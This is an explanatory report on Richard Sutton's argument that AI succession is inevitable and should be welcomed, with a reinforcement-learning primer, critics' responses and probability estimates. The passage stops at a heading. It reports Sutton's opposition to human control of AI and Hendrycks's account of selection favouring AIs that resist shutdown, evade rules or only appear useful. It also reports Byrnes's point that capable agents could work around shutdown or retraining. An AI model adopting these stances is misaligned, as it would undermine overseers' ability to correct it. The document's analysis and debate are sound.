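# Richard Sutton and the case for AI succession among reinforcement-learning pioneers

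## Reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and the idea of AI succession

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Engineers used it to build programs that beat the best human players at backgammon and Go, and developers now also use it to improve the reasoning of chatbots. Richard Sutton, a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta in Canada, is one of the field's founders. He also holds the unusual view that machines more intelligent than people, or technologically enhanced people, will eventually take over most of the power and resources that present-day humans hold, that nobody can prevent this, and that people should welcome it instead of trying to keep AI under control.

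Succession is the usual name for that transfer of power and resources, and successionism is the view that people should accept or welcome it. Someone can expect succession without being a successionist. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that he agreed with his whole argument that succession is inevitable, then pressed him on how anyone could make the outcome good.

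Sutton's scientific reputation rests on two families of methods, temporal-difference learning and policy gradients, and on the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998, second edition 2018), which he wrote with Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They shared the 2024 Turing Award, which *AI's architect* (MacPherson, 2025) calls the most prestigious prize in computing science. Many people outside the field know Sutton for "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay arguing that methods that scale with computing power eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge researchers build in. He moved to Alberta in 2003, in remission from a cancer that he expected to kill him, as he recalled in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He later also worked for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In July 2026 he left the startup Keen Technologies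 to found his own company, Oak Lab, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026).

### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever learns and acts, such as a program, a robot or an animal. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action, and the world returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number. *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (Wang, 2025) reports Sutton's version of this from a conference in Shanghai. He said that experience consists of these three signals passing back and forth between agent and world, and that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can predict and control its input signals, especially reward. Whoever sets up the problem decides what earns reward. Sutton told Patel that for a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it is perhaps getting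 nuts.

Suppose a simulated squirrel is at the foot of a tree, with a bird feeder hanging from a branch. Its observation is what it can see from there. It can climb, jump at the feeder from the ground, or wander off. The designer has set a reward of 10 for reaching the seeds and −1 for climbing, because climbing is tiring. The squirrel's *policy* is its rule for how likely it is to choose each action in a given situation. Its *value function* is its learned prediction of the reward still to come from a given situation. The squirrel starts with poor predictions and corrects them as it goes.

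It needs the predictions because rewards come late. The seeds arrive only at the end, by which time the squirrel has done many things, some useful and some not. It could wait for the end and then credit or blame every step along the way, but that is slow. Temporal-difference learning instead corrects each prediction against the next one, using the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

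Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the one it has just reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and V is the value function. The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less. The first two terms together are a new estimate of the value of s, made one step later, after the agent has received r. The last term is the old estimate, so δ measures how much better or worse things are going than the agent predicted.

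Suppose the squirrel currently values the foot of the tree at 4 and the branch above the feeder at 8, and that γ is 0.9. When it climbs, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 2.2, where the −1 reflects the effort of climbing. The error is positive because the squirrel is better placed than it expected, even after that effort. It therefore raises its value for the foot of the tree by some fraction of the error (a tenth would take it from 4 to 4.22) and becomes a little more likely to climb next time. If it had valued the branch at only 3, the error would have been −2.3, and it would have lowered that value and become less likely to climb. The squirrel makes these adjustments before it has eaten any seeds. Over many attempts, the value of the seeds spreads backwards from the feeder to the branch and then to the ground.

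Sutton explains the same mechanism with chess. A player who captures a piece thinks a win is more likely, and that rise in the predicted chance of winning reinforces the move immediately, before the game ends. He thinks the mechanism also applies to much longer projects. A startup founder may wait ten years for a payoff, but signs of progress reinforce the steps along the way.

Patel raised roughly the worry that a reward of one number per step might be too little information to learn a whole world from. Sutton answered that a full agent has four parts: a policy, a value function, perception, and a transition model. Perception turns raw sensation into a sense of where the agent now is, and the transition model is the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it does this or that. The agent learns the transition model from everything it senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part.

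### Experience and human text

Developers first train a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict human text. The model guesses the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) to make the author's actual word more likely. Every guess can therefore be checked against a correct answer, whereas the squirrel is never shown the correct jump and learns how good a jump was only by making it.

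Sutton concludes from this that language models don't understand the world. He told Patel that they mimic people who do, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also said they have no goal, because predicting a word changes nothing outside the model. He made the same argument at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *图灵奖得主重磅发言：AI还"比较弱小且不可靠"* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, he said language models lack a reward signal and so cannot know whether an action was good or bad. He called present AI weak and unreliable but also very useful.

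Patel replied that developers usually train a language model further after the text-prediction stage, often with rewards, and that a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad does seem to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton conceded that such systems can have a goal in mathematics, and that their makers do in some way give them the goal of finding a proof. He maintained that the physical world is different, because there an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions and cannot compute them from assumptions. Even so, "no goal" describes the first stage of a language model's training much better than it describes the finished product.

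The more robust difference is what happens after release. Most language models' weights then stay fixed, so a model can use what a user tells it within a conversation but does not permanently learn from it. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and the co-founder of Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that he did not object to any amount of training before release, only to stopping there. He also named exceptions, including the autocomplete model in the coding tool Cursor, whose makers update the model's weights from the behaviour of many users at once. Sutton and Javed want an AI that learns mainly from its own stream of observations, actions and rewards, which can be called an experiential agent. It would keep changing its weights for as long as it ran, which is what continual learning means.

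Learning from experience bears on succession because the successor Sutton has in mind is a system that would keep acquiring knowledge no human had selected for it, rather than a larger chatbot. In *The future of AI*, his undated abstract for a lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, the first of his three big points is learning from experience, and the third is that AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe.

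### What succession could mean

People who argue about succession may have any of four outcomes in mind: humans might stop being the most capable beings, lose the power to make the decisions that shape the world, merge with machines so that the successors were in some sense still people, or die out. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a weaker party may have little power and still live well. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that working-age adults could kill their pets and their frail retired parents and take their belongings, but do not because they like having them around.

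Sutton predicts the first outcome without qualification. Two of the four steps in his argument that AI succession is inevitable are that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and that they will not stop at the human level.

They also cover the second, though less exactly. The last step, as Sutton gave it to Patel, is that over time "the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power". He did not say how much would remain for everybody else. In a 2023 talk on succession, he said that AI would become "more important in almost all ways than ordinary humans", a line quoted by Park and Tegmark (2023) in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. He also does not think most people have much power to lose. He told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states.

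Sutton's idea of succession includes humans who merge with technology. In the Patel interview he called succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable, and Turing Post had already quoted him as saying that "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors". In the earlier wording enhanced people come first and AIs follow, whereas in the later one they are alternatives. If people alive today could become the augmented humans, succession would change them rather than replace them. Sutton seems open to fairly radical versions of this. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he suggested that humans may one day rebuild their minds digitally after death, as China Daily's *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026) reported. The Patel interview offers one assurance to people who would rather stay as they are, which is that change should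 be voluntary and not something others impose.

Critics accuse Sutton of endorsing human extinction, which he denies. The accusation is based largely on the same 2023 talk. Park and Tegmark quote lines from it saying that AIs would "rather quickly" displace humans from existence, and that humans should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". These lines closely resemble a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sutton was probably quoting. If so, they show that he was willing to present the passage approvingly, but they are weaker evidence of what he predicts. In other lines from the same extract, which need no such caution, Sutton says that people should not resist succession and should ask themselves why they would want greater beings "kept subservient to us".

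In his post, Byrnes reports that Sutton says he is not "arguing in favor of human extinction". Byrnes still finds the matter complicated because, on his reading, Sutton describes extinction as a likely part of the future he hopes for. Byrnes suggests that Sutton may think the only alternative to building superintelligence as fast as possible, at the risk of extinction, is never building it and living under a permanent global dictatorship that enforces the ban. Someone who believed that could choose to build it and still consider extinction bad. Byrnes thinks these are not the only options, and concludes that Sutton is mistaken but does not want everyone dead.

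That verdict carries some weight because it comes from one of Sutton's harshest critics. Byrnes's explanation for it is, as he acknowledges, a conjecture about what Sutton believes. Sutton's own statements are narrower. He told Patel that both good and bad outcomes are possible, and his four steps do not rule out extinction.

### The work Sutton opposes

Control-focused alignment aims to keep AI systems pursuing goals that humans set, and open to human correction. According to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton criticized this approach at a Toronto conference in 2023, arguing that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and asking who has the authority to decide their goals.

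Its proponents would describe it differently, and they start from a premise that Sutton shares. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that people have to plan for AI systems that exceed human capabilities, and that almost nobody thinks such systems are impossible. He concludes that human control is essential and that only provably beneficial systems are acceptable.

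Byrnes frames the technical problem as what source code programmers should write if they want a highly capable AI to try to do X, or to care about Y for its own sake. When an agent misbehaves today, its developers switch it off, change the reward and try again. But an agent that plans well enough would foresee this and work around it, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

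Byrnes wants AIs that care about human welfare of their own accord, not servants, and he calls it a bad plan to build hostile AIs and rely on restraining them. So the label covers two aims, keeping the power to correct a system and shaping what the system wants, and the charge of slavery applies mainly to the first. Sutton is less opposed to the second than his rhetoric suggests. When Patel compared alignment to giving children good values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on, but he did not object to teaching general principles. He also makes exceptions to his opposition to the first aim. Rifat reports that Sutton did not want unrestricted autonomy for systems such as self-driving cars, and thought only that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools.

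### What Sutton has said since 2023

Sutton had already set out most of his position in the Toronto session and his 2023 succession talk in Shanghai. In Toronto he suggested that AIs might assert themselves as humanity's successors, and urged people to celebrate this as an extension of their civilisation's progress. In Shanghai he called succession inevitable. Neither record is a full transcript. Rifat gives a summary, and Park and Tegmark selected lines to illustrate attitudes they think weaken resistance to AI.

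In a spring 2025 talk quoted by Byrnes, Sutton said that people already assume AIs will be terrible and will not cooperate, even though these systems do not exist yet. In May 2025 he spoke in Edmonton at the annual conference of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). The summary in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) covers the era of experience, which concerns learning from experience. The "Age of Design" is Sutton's name for the stage of cosmic history in which designed things, including AIs, take over from things that copy themselves.

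Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that Sutton, speaking in Shanghai on 11 September 2025, called fear of AI exaggerated and said that people and organisations who benefit from the fear were stoking it. His interview with Patel the same month contains the fullest version of his case for succession in his own words: the four steps, the mixture of possible outcomes, and the plea for voluntary change. He also admitted there that whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers feels to him like a choice, which he finds puzzling because people hold their views on it so strongly.

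Sutton's lectures and interviews in 2026 varied a good deal with the audience. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May, he talked about the design of agents, judging by The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In June he debated the anthropologist Xiang Biao in Beijing. In an edited Chinese transcript, 知识分子's *关于AI未来，图灵奖得主萨顿与人文学者项飙的一场激辩* (2026), he repeats the four steps almost unchanged and calls succession unavoidable in a certain sense. He described humans as catalysts, midwives or pioneers. He said individuals remain free to choose their own lives, but advised them against trying to steer the outcome for the world.

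On 19 July, again in Shanghai, he told China Daily that humans and AI can coexist only if they respect each other. He also spoke to the press for almost forty minutes that day, and the transcript by Jin Yezi (金叶子, 2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, contains nothing on succession. In it he describes a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where people are to raise robots as individuals with the potential to grow, until the robots join human society and serve it. The word "serve" seems at odds with his earlier complaints about AIs as servants, though his words were translated and edited before publication. He also cites an industry estimate that general intelligence will arrive around 2040, possibly ten years sooner or twenty years later. He claims that succession will come, which is consistent with thinking today's systems are weak.

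In August 2026, Sutton made the remark that looks most like a retreat. He and Javed were telling the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital what would follow if everything went right at Oak Lab when Alfred Lin, one of the hosts, asked whether humans would become irrelevant. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton answered, adding that the world would become more exciting and more interesting for humans.

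Sutton's core position has not changed. In Beijing in June 2026 he made the same argument he had made to Patel nine months earlier, and reached the conclusion he had announced in Shanghai in 2023. His tone has changed somewhat, from talk of bowing out in 2023 to talk of voluntary change and mutual respect in 2025 and 2026. It would be easy to read too much into his August answer, which he gave to investors on a day when, as he mentioned, he had also talked to them about investing. The answer is also consistent with his other statements. He has said that AI will have most of the power, which does not imply that people will cease to matter, and he has denied that they will.

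## Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton gave his four-step argument twice in September 2025, in a speech in Shanghai and in the interview with Patel. The interview records his own words. For the speech, this report relies on an official summary by the Shanghai Municipal Government, which lists the steps as four tenets of realistic forecasting about AI.

| Step | Interview | Shanghai summary |
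|---|---|---|
| Authority | No government or organisation gives humanity one dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world | A lack of global consensus |
| Understanding | Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works | The eventual creation of true intelligence |
| Going further | They will not stop at human level and will reach superintelligence | The surpassing of current human intelligence |
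| Power | Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power | The natural flow of power to the most intelligent agents |

The two versions differ a little. In Shanghai the step is creating intelligence, whereas Sutton told Patel that researchers would figure out how it works, and people can create something without understanding it. In Shanghai he also referred to "current" human intelligence, which fits his view that enhanced humans may be among the successors. In the interview, he used "inevitable" in the step about power as well as in the conclusion, so he assumes part of the certainty he is arguing for.

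The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made a similar but more qualified argument. He argued that AI as intelligent as an average human will arrive within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades after that, and superintelligence within further decades. He qualified each stage with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention.

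Sutton's argument sets no time limit. His claim about authority is meant to rule out active prevention, but none of the four steps rules out a disaster. He was more careful in *Creating Human-level AI*, an undated set of slides apparently from about 2015. On one slide, he asks whether human-level AI, if it is possible, will inevitably happen. He answers "No", because people might destroy themselves first, then adds "Very probably, say 90%".

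### Whether anyone could prevent it

Preventing succession would not require a world government, though Sutton is right that no authority runs the world. Countries can disagree about almost everything else and still restrict a single technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has joined, governments have phased out nearly all the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Such agreements have also failed, as when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

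Limiting AI would require all the states and companies able to build the most capable systems to hold back, and each would need a way to check that the others were doing so. No such arrangement existed by December 2026. Governments had held talks about the risks and signed declarations, and a few had required AI companies to publish safety plans. But no treaty limited how capable a system could be, and no international body had the power to halt work on one.

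That record supports Sutton's description of the present, but his conclusion that succession is inevitable also requires that humans never coordinate well enough to prevent it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, that people shouldn't accept AI dominance as their only option or assume that humans will always be unable to coordinate. He gives no evidence that they will succeed, but Sutton is the one claiming that the outcome is certain.

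Sutton gave a better reason in his old slides than he gave Patel. He wrote that strong economic incentives push towards human-level and superhuman AI at every small step, and that nobody is likely to forbid or control it because there is "too much value, too many independent actors". This argument is specific to AI. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer at a tolerable cost, and no country expected a military advantage from keeping them, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might lose a great deal.

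The number of independent actors also depends on how hard AI is to build. According to The Tech, Sutton said in his May 2026 lecture that the core design of a generally intelligent agent might fit in about five pages of code. He and Javed told Sequoia Capital that a mind with a trillion parameters might run on 20 watts within five to ten years, although Javed said this is impossible with current technology. If they are right, a treaty would eventually have to cover anyone with a computer and a copy of the code. There are far fewer builders to watch as long as the leading systems need huge data centres.

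This part of the argument is in some tension with Sutton's politics. In a June 2025 lecture in Singapore, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he urged people to "resist the calls for centralised control". If central control of AI cannot happen, it is hard to see why anyone should resist it. Sutton could reply that a failed attempt would still do harm, and he did warn in the same lecture that central authorities might abuse their power or slow everything down. But he would then be accepting that people's choices can change a good deal about how AI develops.

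### Human-level AI and beyond

The argument does not require researchers to figure out intelligence, because a machine could take power without anyone knowing how it worked. Developers already build language models whose inner workings they understand only in part, and Chalmers describes another route that requires no theory of intelligence. He argues that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate its processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be an AI. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether such a system would be conscious, since a system that acts superintelligently would transform the world either way.

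Sutton prefers the stronger claim because people in his Age of Design would understand the intelligence they make, unlike the intelligence of their children. That understanding would let them change it in different ways and at different speeds. This is part of his picture of the successors, but his forecast of succession does not depend on it.

Sutton does not think researchers are close to finished. In the May 2026 lecture he said that his own design requires reliable continual learning, which the field had needed for 40 years, and that "we don't have it yet". A conventional network that keeps learning may forget what it knew, or gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton thinks solutions are taking shape, and he told Sequoia Capital that the forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm.

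Sutton argues in his slides that engineering can take AI beyond human level. Evolution built the human brain out of limited materials by small changes, each of which had to work at the time. Designers can use other materials, make large jumps and test ideas much faster. "How could there not be something we can improve?", he asks. Chalmers takes a further argument from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better at it than people could therefore design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still.

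Good expected this process to be explosive. Critics doubt that improvements would continue so quickly, since each may be harder to find than the last. This objection matters much less to Sutton's argument, which would still hold if machines passed human level slowly and kept improving for two centuries. Programs passed the best human players at chess and Go long ago, and nothing suggests that human ability is a natural ceiling in other fields.

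The claims that people will build human-level AI and then go further are the best supported of the four steps. The main way they could fail is if people decide to stop or suffer a catastrophe first, so they depend partly on the dispute about prevention.

### Whether intelligence brings power

In his slides and in the Patel interview, Sutton uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Achieving goals also takes other things, such as a body, money, legal rights and the help of others. A brilliant system with none of these can do very little until somebody provides them or it finds a way to get them. The definition also does not specify the system's goals, and some goals require much more power than others.

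Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, questioned the connection between intelligence and dominance when he appeared with Sutton in Toronto in 2023. According to Rifat, he thought people who equate intelligence with a place in a dominance hierarchy distort the discussion of AI risk. He said that people who worry about smarter beings exterminating less smart ones forget that there are "virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". Sutton agreed, and said he was trying to develop approaches that avoid dominance.

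Agüera y Arcas was talking about extermination, however, and Sutton's premise is about resources and power. The more intelligent party can end up with nearly everything while the other survives. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates this with tigers and gorillas, which are stronger than people but now depend entirely on people to survive. If the historical record includes animals, it is also worse than Agüera y Arcas suggested, since humans hunted the moa and Steller's sea cow to extinction.

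Although comparisons between species support Sutton's argument, comparisons among people do not. The most intelligent people rarely run governments or own the most property. Power among humans depends heavily on office, inheritance, force and the loyalty of others. Sutton's own remark that most people have no say over atom bombs or nation states is about institutions, and nobody would attribute that lack of say to most people being less intelligent than their rulers.

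It isn't obvious which comparison fits AI. An AI system starts out inside human institutions as a company's property, and in that respect resembles a gifted employee with no legal rights. But people differ little from one another in intelligence, and an AI might exceed people by as much as people exceed gorillas. Hendrycks conservatively estimates that computer hardware runs about a million times faster than neurons, so a machine thinking at that speed would have the equivalent of eleven days to consider each second of a negotiation. An AI could also copy itself. With these advantages, it might gain a lot of power even if it was no wiser than a person.

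One common argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily with more resources, and will struggle to achieve it once switched off, so agents with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and protect themselves. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. He has a point, because an agent can see that more power would be useful and still not want it enough to act, especially if its designers gave it goals with limits.

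Even if AI systems never sought power, people might give it to them, which would be enough for succession. Hendrycks considers this the most obvious route.

### Hendrycks's version of the forecast

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to be the main reason AI ends up in charge, without anyone having to decide that it should be. Companies and governments give AI systems more and more tasks because the systems are cheaper, faster and more reliable than human workers. At first, people check the results carefully. After months or years without a serious mistake, they drop the checks to save money and set vaguer tasks, such as running a whole marketing campaign. These tasks may require access to bank accounts or the power to hire and fire. Organisations that refuse to delegate this much fall behind those that do.

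He then argues that natural selection would shape the systems that receive this power. Even without genes or sex, selection operates wherever three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities. New systems resemble old ones because developers copy or adapt what worked, and even a system trained from scratch usually reuses earlier designs and data. Some systems also spread faster because more customers adopt them.

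Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. When copies are exactly like their originals, it reduces to:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait a variant has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov, is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Suppose half of the AI agents in use have strict rules ("never break the law") and half have loose ones ("don't get caught breaking the law"). Strict agents leave one copy each and loose agents leave 1.2, because an agent with loose rules has more options and sometimes makes more money. If z is 1 for loose agents and 0 for strict ones, the covariance is 0.05 and the average number of copies is 1.1. The share of loose agents therefore rises by about 0.045,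 from 50 to 54.5 percent. After ten rounds at the same rates, it would be 86 percent.

Hendrycks calls the traits that spread this way selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Because developers can produce new versions quickly, millions of generations might pass within a human lifetime.

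In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to domestication. Breeders decided which dogs and cattle would reproduce, and often chose docile ones. People who choose among AI systems can likewise choose obedient and harmless ones, even in a ruthless market. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent systems "went feral", reproducing without human help and competing with each other, selfish ones could be expected to win.

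The comparison works well for AI systems whose behaviour people can judge, as a farmer can judge whether a dog bites. But customers choose an AI system based on what they can see, and Hendrycks notes that a system can also win customers by only appearing useful. He adds that when people reward a system for being right, they are rewarding it for what they believe to be right. The more a system's knowledge exceeds its users', the less able they are to breed it for honesty. How much domestication protects people therefore depends on how well they can test AI systems more capable than themselves.

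Sutton hopes that AIs and people will cooperate, but it is an open question whether cooperative agents could withstand competition. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?" whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that do everything they can to replicate and consume resources.

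Hendrycks names Sutton among the leading figures whose views on AI taking over deeply alarm him. He thinks many of them confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave humans a harmful appetite for sugar and a tendency to favour their own kin, and it could leave AI systems locked in conflicts that would be bad for them as well. He therefore wants developers to design AI agents' motives carefully and constrain what they can do, and he wants institutions that reward cooperation. He also allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop natural selection by preventing the competition.

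Hendrycks and Sutton foresee much the same future if nobody intervenes. Hendrycks explains more fully how AI would gain power, and his explanation does not depend on intelligence attracting power by itself. They disagree about inevitability mainly because Hendrycks treats the lack of coordination as a problem people might solve, while Sutton takes it as given.

### How certain the conclusion is

An argument with four uncertain steps is less certain than any one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.8 chance that nobody prevents succession, a 0.95 chance that researchers work out intelligence, a 0.95 chance that they go past human level, and a 0.7 chance that the most intelligent agents then gain most of the power. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is:

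0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.51

A person could therefore think every step is likely, and two of them nearly certain, but give the argument only about an even chance of being right. For the conclusion to be 95 percent likely, four equally likely steps would each need a probability of almost 99 percent.

The steps are not independent. Whatever method takes researchers to human level may well take them further, and the further they go, the more likely the machines are to gain power. Other connections weaken Sutton's argument. A frightening demonstration of superhuman AI might persuade governments to coordinate after all. It might also give one government or company the means to dominate the rest, creating an authority with a single point of view. With the numbers above, the chance that all four steps hold is between 0.4 and 0.7 whatever the connections are. It can be no higher than 0.7, the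 chance of the least likely step, and no lower than 0.4, because the chances of the separate failures (0.2, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3) add up to 0.6.

These figures measure how likely it is that all four steps of Sutton's argument are true. Succession itself is somewhat more likely, because it could also happen in ways his argument leaves out. For instance, a world government might build powerful AI and lose control of it, or deliberately hand over power.

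Sutton could answer that he set no deadline, but unlimited time guarantees a possible event only if nothing can rule it out for good. Suppose that in any given year succession is nine times as likely as an event that would make it permanently impossible, such as human extinction before anyone builds a successor. Then the chance that succession ever happens is 90 percent. A long wait also makes the claim about authority harder to defend, because the lack of a world government today, though good evidence about the next ten years, is poor evidence about the next five hundred.

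His own dates are fairly loose. In the old slides he gave human-level AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040, and a 10 percent chance of never arriving. He also projected that a computer would become world champion at Go in 2025, but AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, so that forecast was too slow. In Singapore in June 2025, according to NUS News, he suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create, and longer still if they were to design and replicate things without prompting. None of these dates is for when machines would hold most of the power, which could be much later.

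Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, also expects AI to take over, but he is less certain. "My guess is that they will take over," he says in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, adding that he hopes he is wrong. Sutton's four steps can probably show only that succession is likely. Sutton's earlier estimate of 90 percent is easier to defend than "inevitable", but it covered only the development of human-level AI, not its rise to power.

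### What inevitability would leave open

If succession were inevitable, trying to prevent it forever would be pointless, but trying to influence it would not be. An inevitable event can still happen decades earlier or later, and that difference could be enormous for people alive today. Whether a delay would do more good than harm is a separate question.

How succession happens would also be undecided. Patel accepted all four steps but still asked what kind of change he was being asked to support. He said that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would have been wise to ask which kind was being proposed. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to a good one and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way. Mowshowitz concludes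 from the interview that Sutton wants people to steer deliberately towards good futures. That reading is generous, because Sutton also stressed how little control people have over the long-term future and advised them to work towards goals in their own lives instead.

The old slides provide more support for it. Sutton writes there that the AIs will not all be under human control, that they will both compete and cooperate with people, and that "we need to set up mechanisms" (social, legal, political and cultural) to make sure this works out well. This would be strange advice if he thought the result was already settled.

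Sutton admitted to Patel that succession could turn out badly. He had been less cautious in Singapore three months earlier, when he called the expected result of AI development an "unalloyed good". The four steps of his argument support only the more cautious statement, since none of them concerns what the successors would value or how they would treat anyone else.

The steps also don't determine who the successors would be. Sutton himself says they might be machines or enhanced humans. He told Sequoia Capital that a single design would produce many different minds, and Javed explained that separate systems would learn different things from different experiences, since no one system could learn everything. If Hendrycks is right about competition, the ones that end up with power would be those best at spreading, which may not be the most intelligent or the ones anybody would have chosen.

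## Sutton's case for welcoming succession, and the moral objections

Even if succession is certain, it could still be bad, so Sutton needs separate reasons for welcoming it. He gave Patel five. AI would complete an old human effort to understand the mind and begin a new stage in the history of the universe. He also said that people can count AIs as their offspring, that humanity's record is poor, and that people who expect to keep their place for ever are acting entitled. Sutton offered these reasons as encouragement to think positively and did not say which mattered most. Several are much better reasons for building AI than for letting it take over.

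### Understanding the mind

Sutton told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better. If researchers work out what intelligence is, he would count that as a great success for the humanities as well as for science, because intelligence is an essential part of being human. Few of his critics would disagree. Building a mind would also be a good test of the theory behind it, since claiming to understand intelligence is easier than producing a working example.

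But researchers would learn how such a mind works by building and studying it, and giving it most of the world's resources would teach them little more. Virologists can be proud of understanding smallpox without wanting to release it. If the aim is for people to think better, enhancing humans would meet it more directly than replacing them with AIs. Succession could also happen without that scientific achievement, if machines that nobody understood came to power.

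### From replication to design

Sutton then asked Patel to set aside being human and take the universe's point of view. He sees four great stages in its history: dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. People do understand the buildings and machines they design, and can change them on purpose. AIs would be designed things that can also design, and Sutton expects them to design other AIs, perhaps with no replication at all. He thinks people should be proud of starting this.

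The physicist Max Tegmark describes similar stages in his book *Life 3.0*, which Shapiro (2026) summarises in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Genes more or less dictate what a tree or an insect does. Humans can also learn and pass on ideas, and a machine could go further by reprogramming itself and upgrading its own hardware. Tegmark agrees with Sutton about the stages but disagrees completely about whether to welcome the next one. With Park, he wrote the paper that uses Sutton's 2023 talk as an example of attitudes that weaken resistance to AI.

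Sutton's description of the new stage also fits his own plans poorly. The designers of his experiential agents would understand the learning algorithm, but each agent's knowledge would come from experience rather than design. Replication would also continue, because software is easy to copy. Sutton told Patel that an AI with spare computing power might send a copy of itself to the other side of the planet to learn something and report back. He warned that the returning copy could bring in viruses or hidden goals and that you could "lose your mind this way" by absorbing them, so an AI exposed to that danger would not fully understand what it is made of.

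Even if Sutton's description of the stages were accurate, it would not show that the next stage is better than the last. Calling the stages great is his own value judgment. Cosmologists expect the stars to burn out eventually, but it does not follow that people should welcome or hasten that.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that natural history favours intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years with little change, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and mass extinctions have not spared the cleverer species. Humans have also used their intelligence to create new threats to their own survival. Klotz adds that an intelligent species will tend to judge success by the things intelligence is good at. This evidence counts against reading the history of life as a ladder with intelligence at the top. Survival is still a poor measure of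 worth, since few people would think a crab's life better than their own just because crabs have been around longer.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the phrase "the point of view of the universe" to express impartiality, the idea that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Taken this way, the standpoint includes the interests of AIs, but it also gives full weight to the interests of every person they might displace. Sutton instead uses it to consider only stages in the universe's development, not individuals.

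Sutton could reply that he values understanding and creativity, and expects designed minds to have more of both. Those are reasonable things to value, but his approval would then depend on what the successors turn out to be like, and we can't infer that from the direction of cosmic history.

### Mind children

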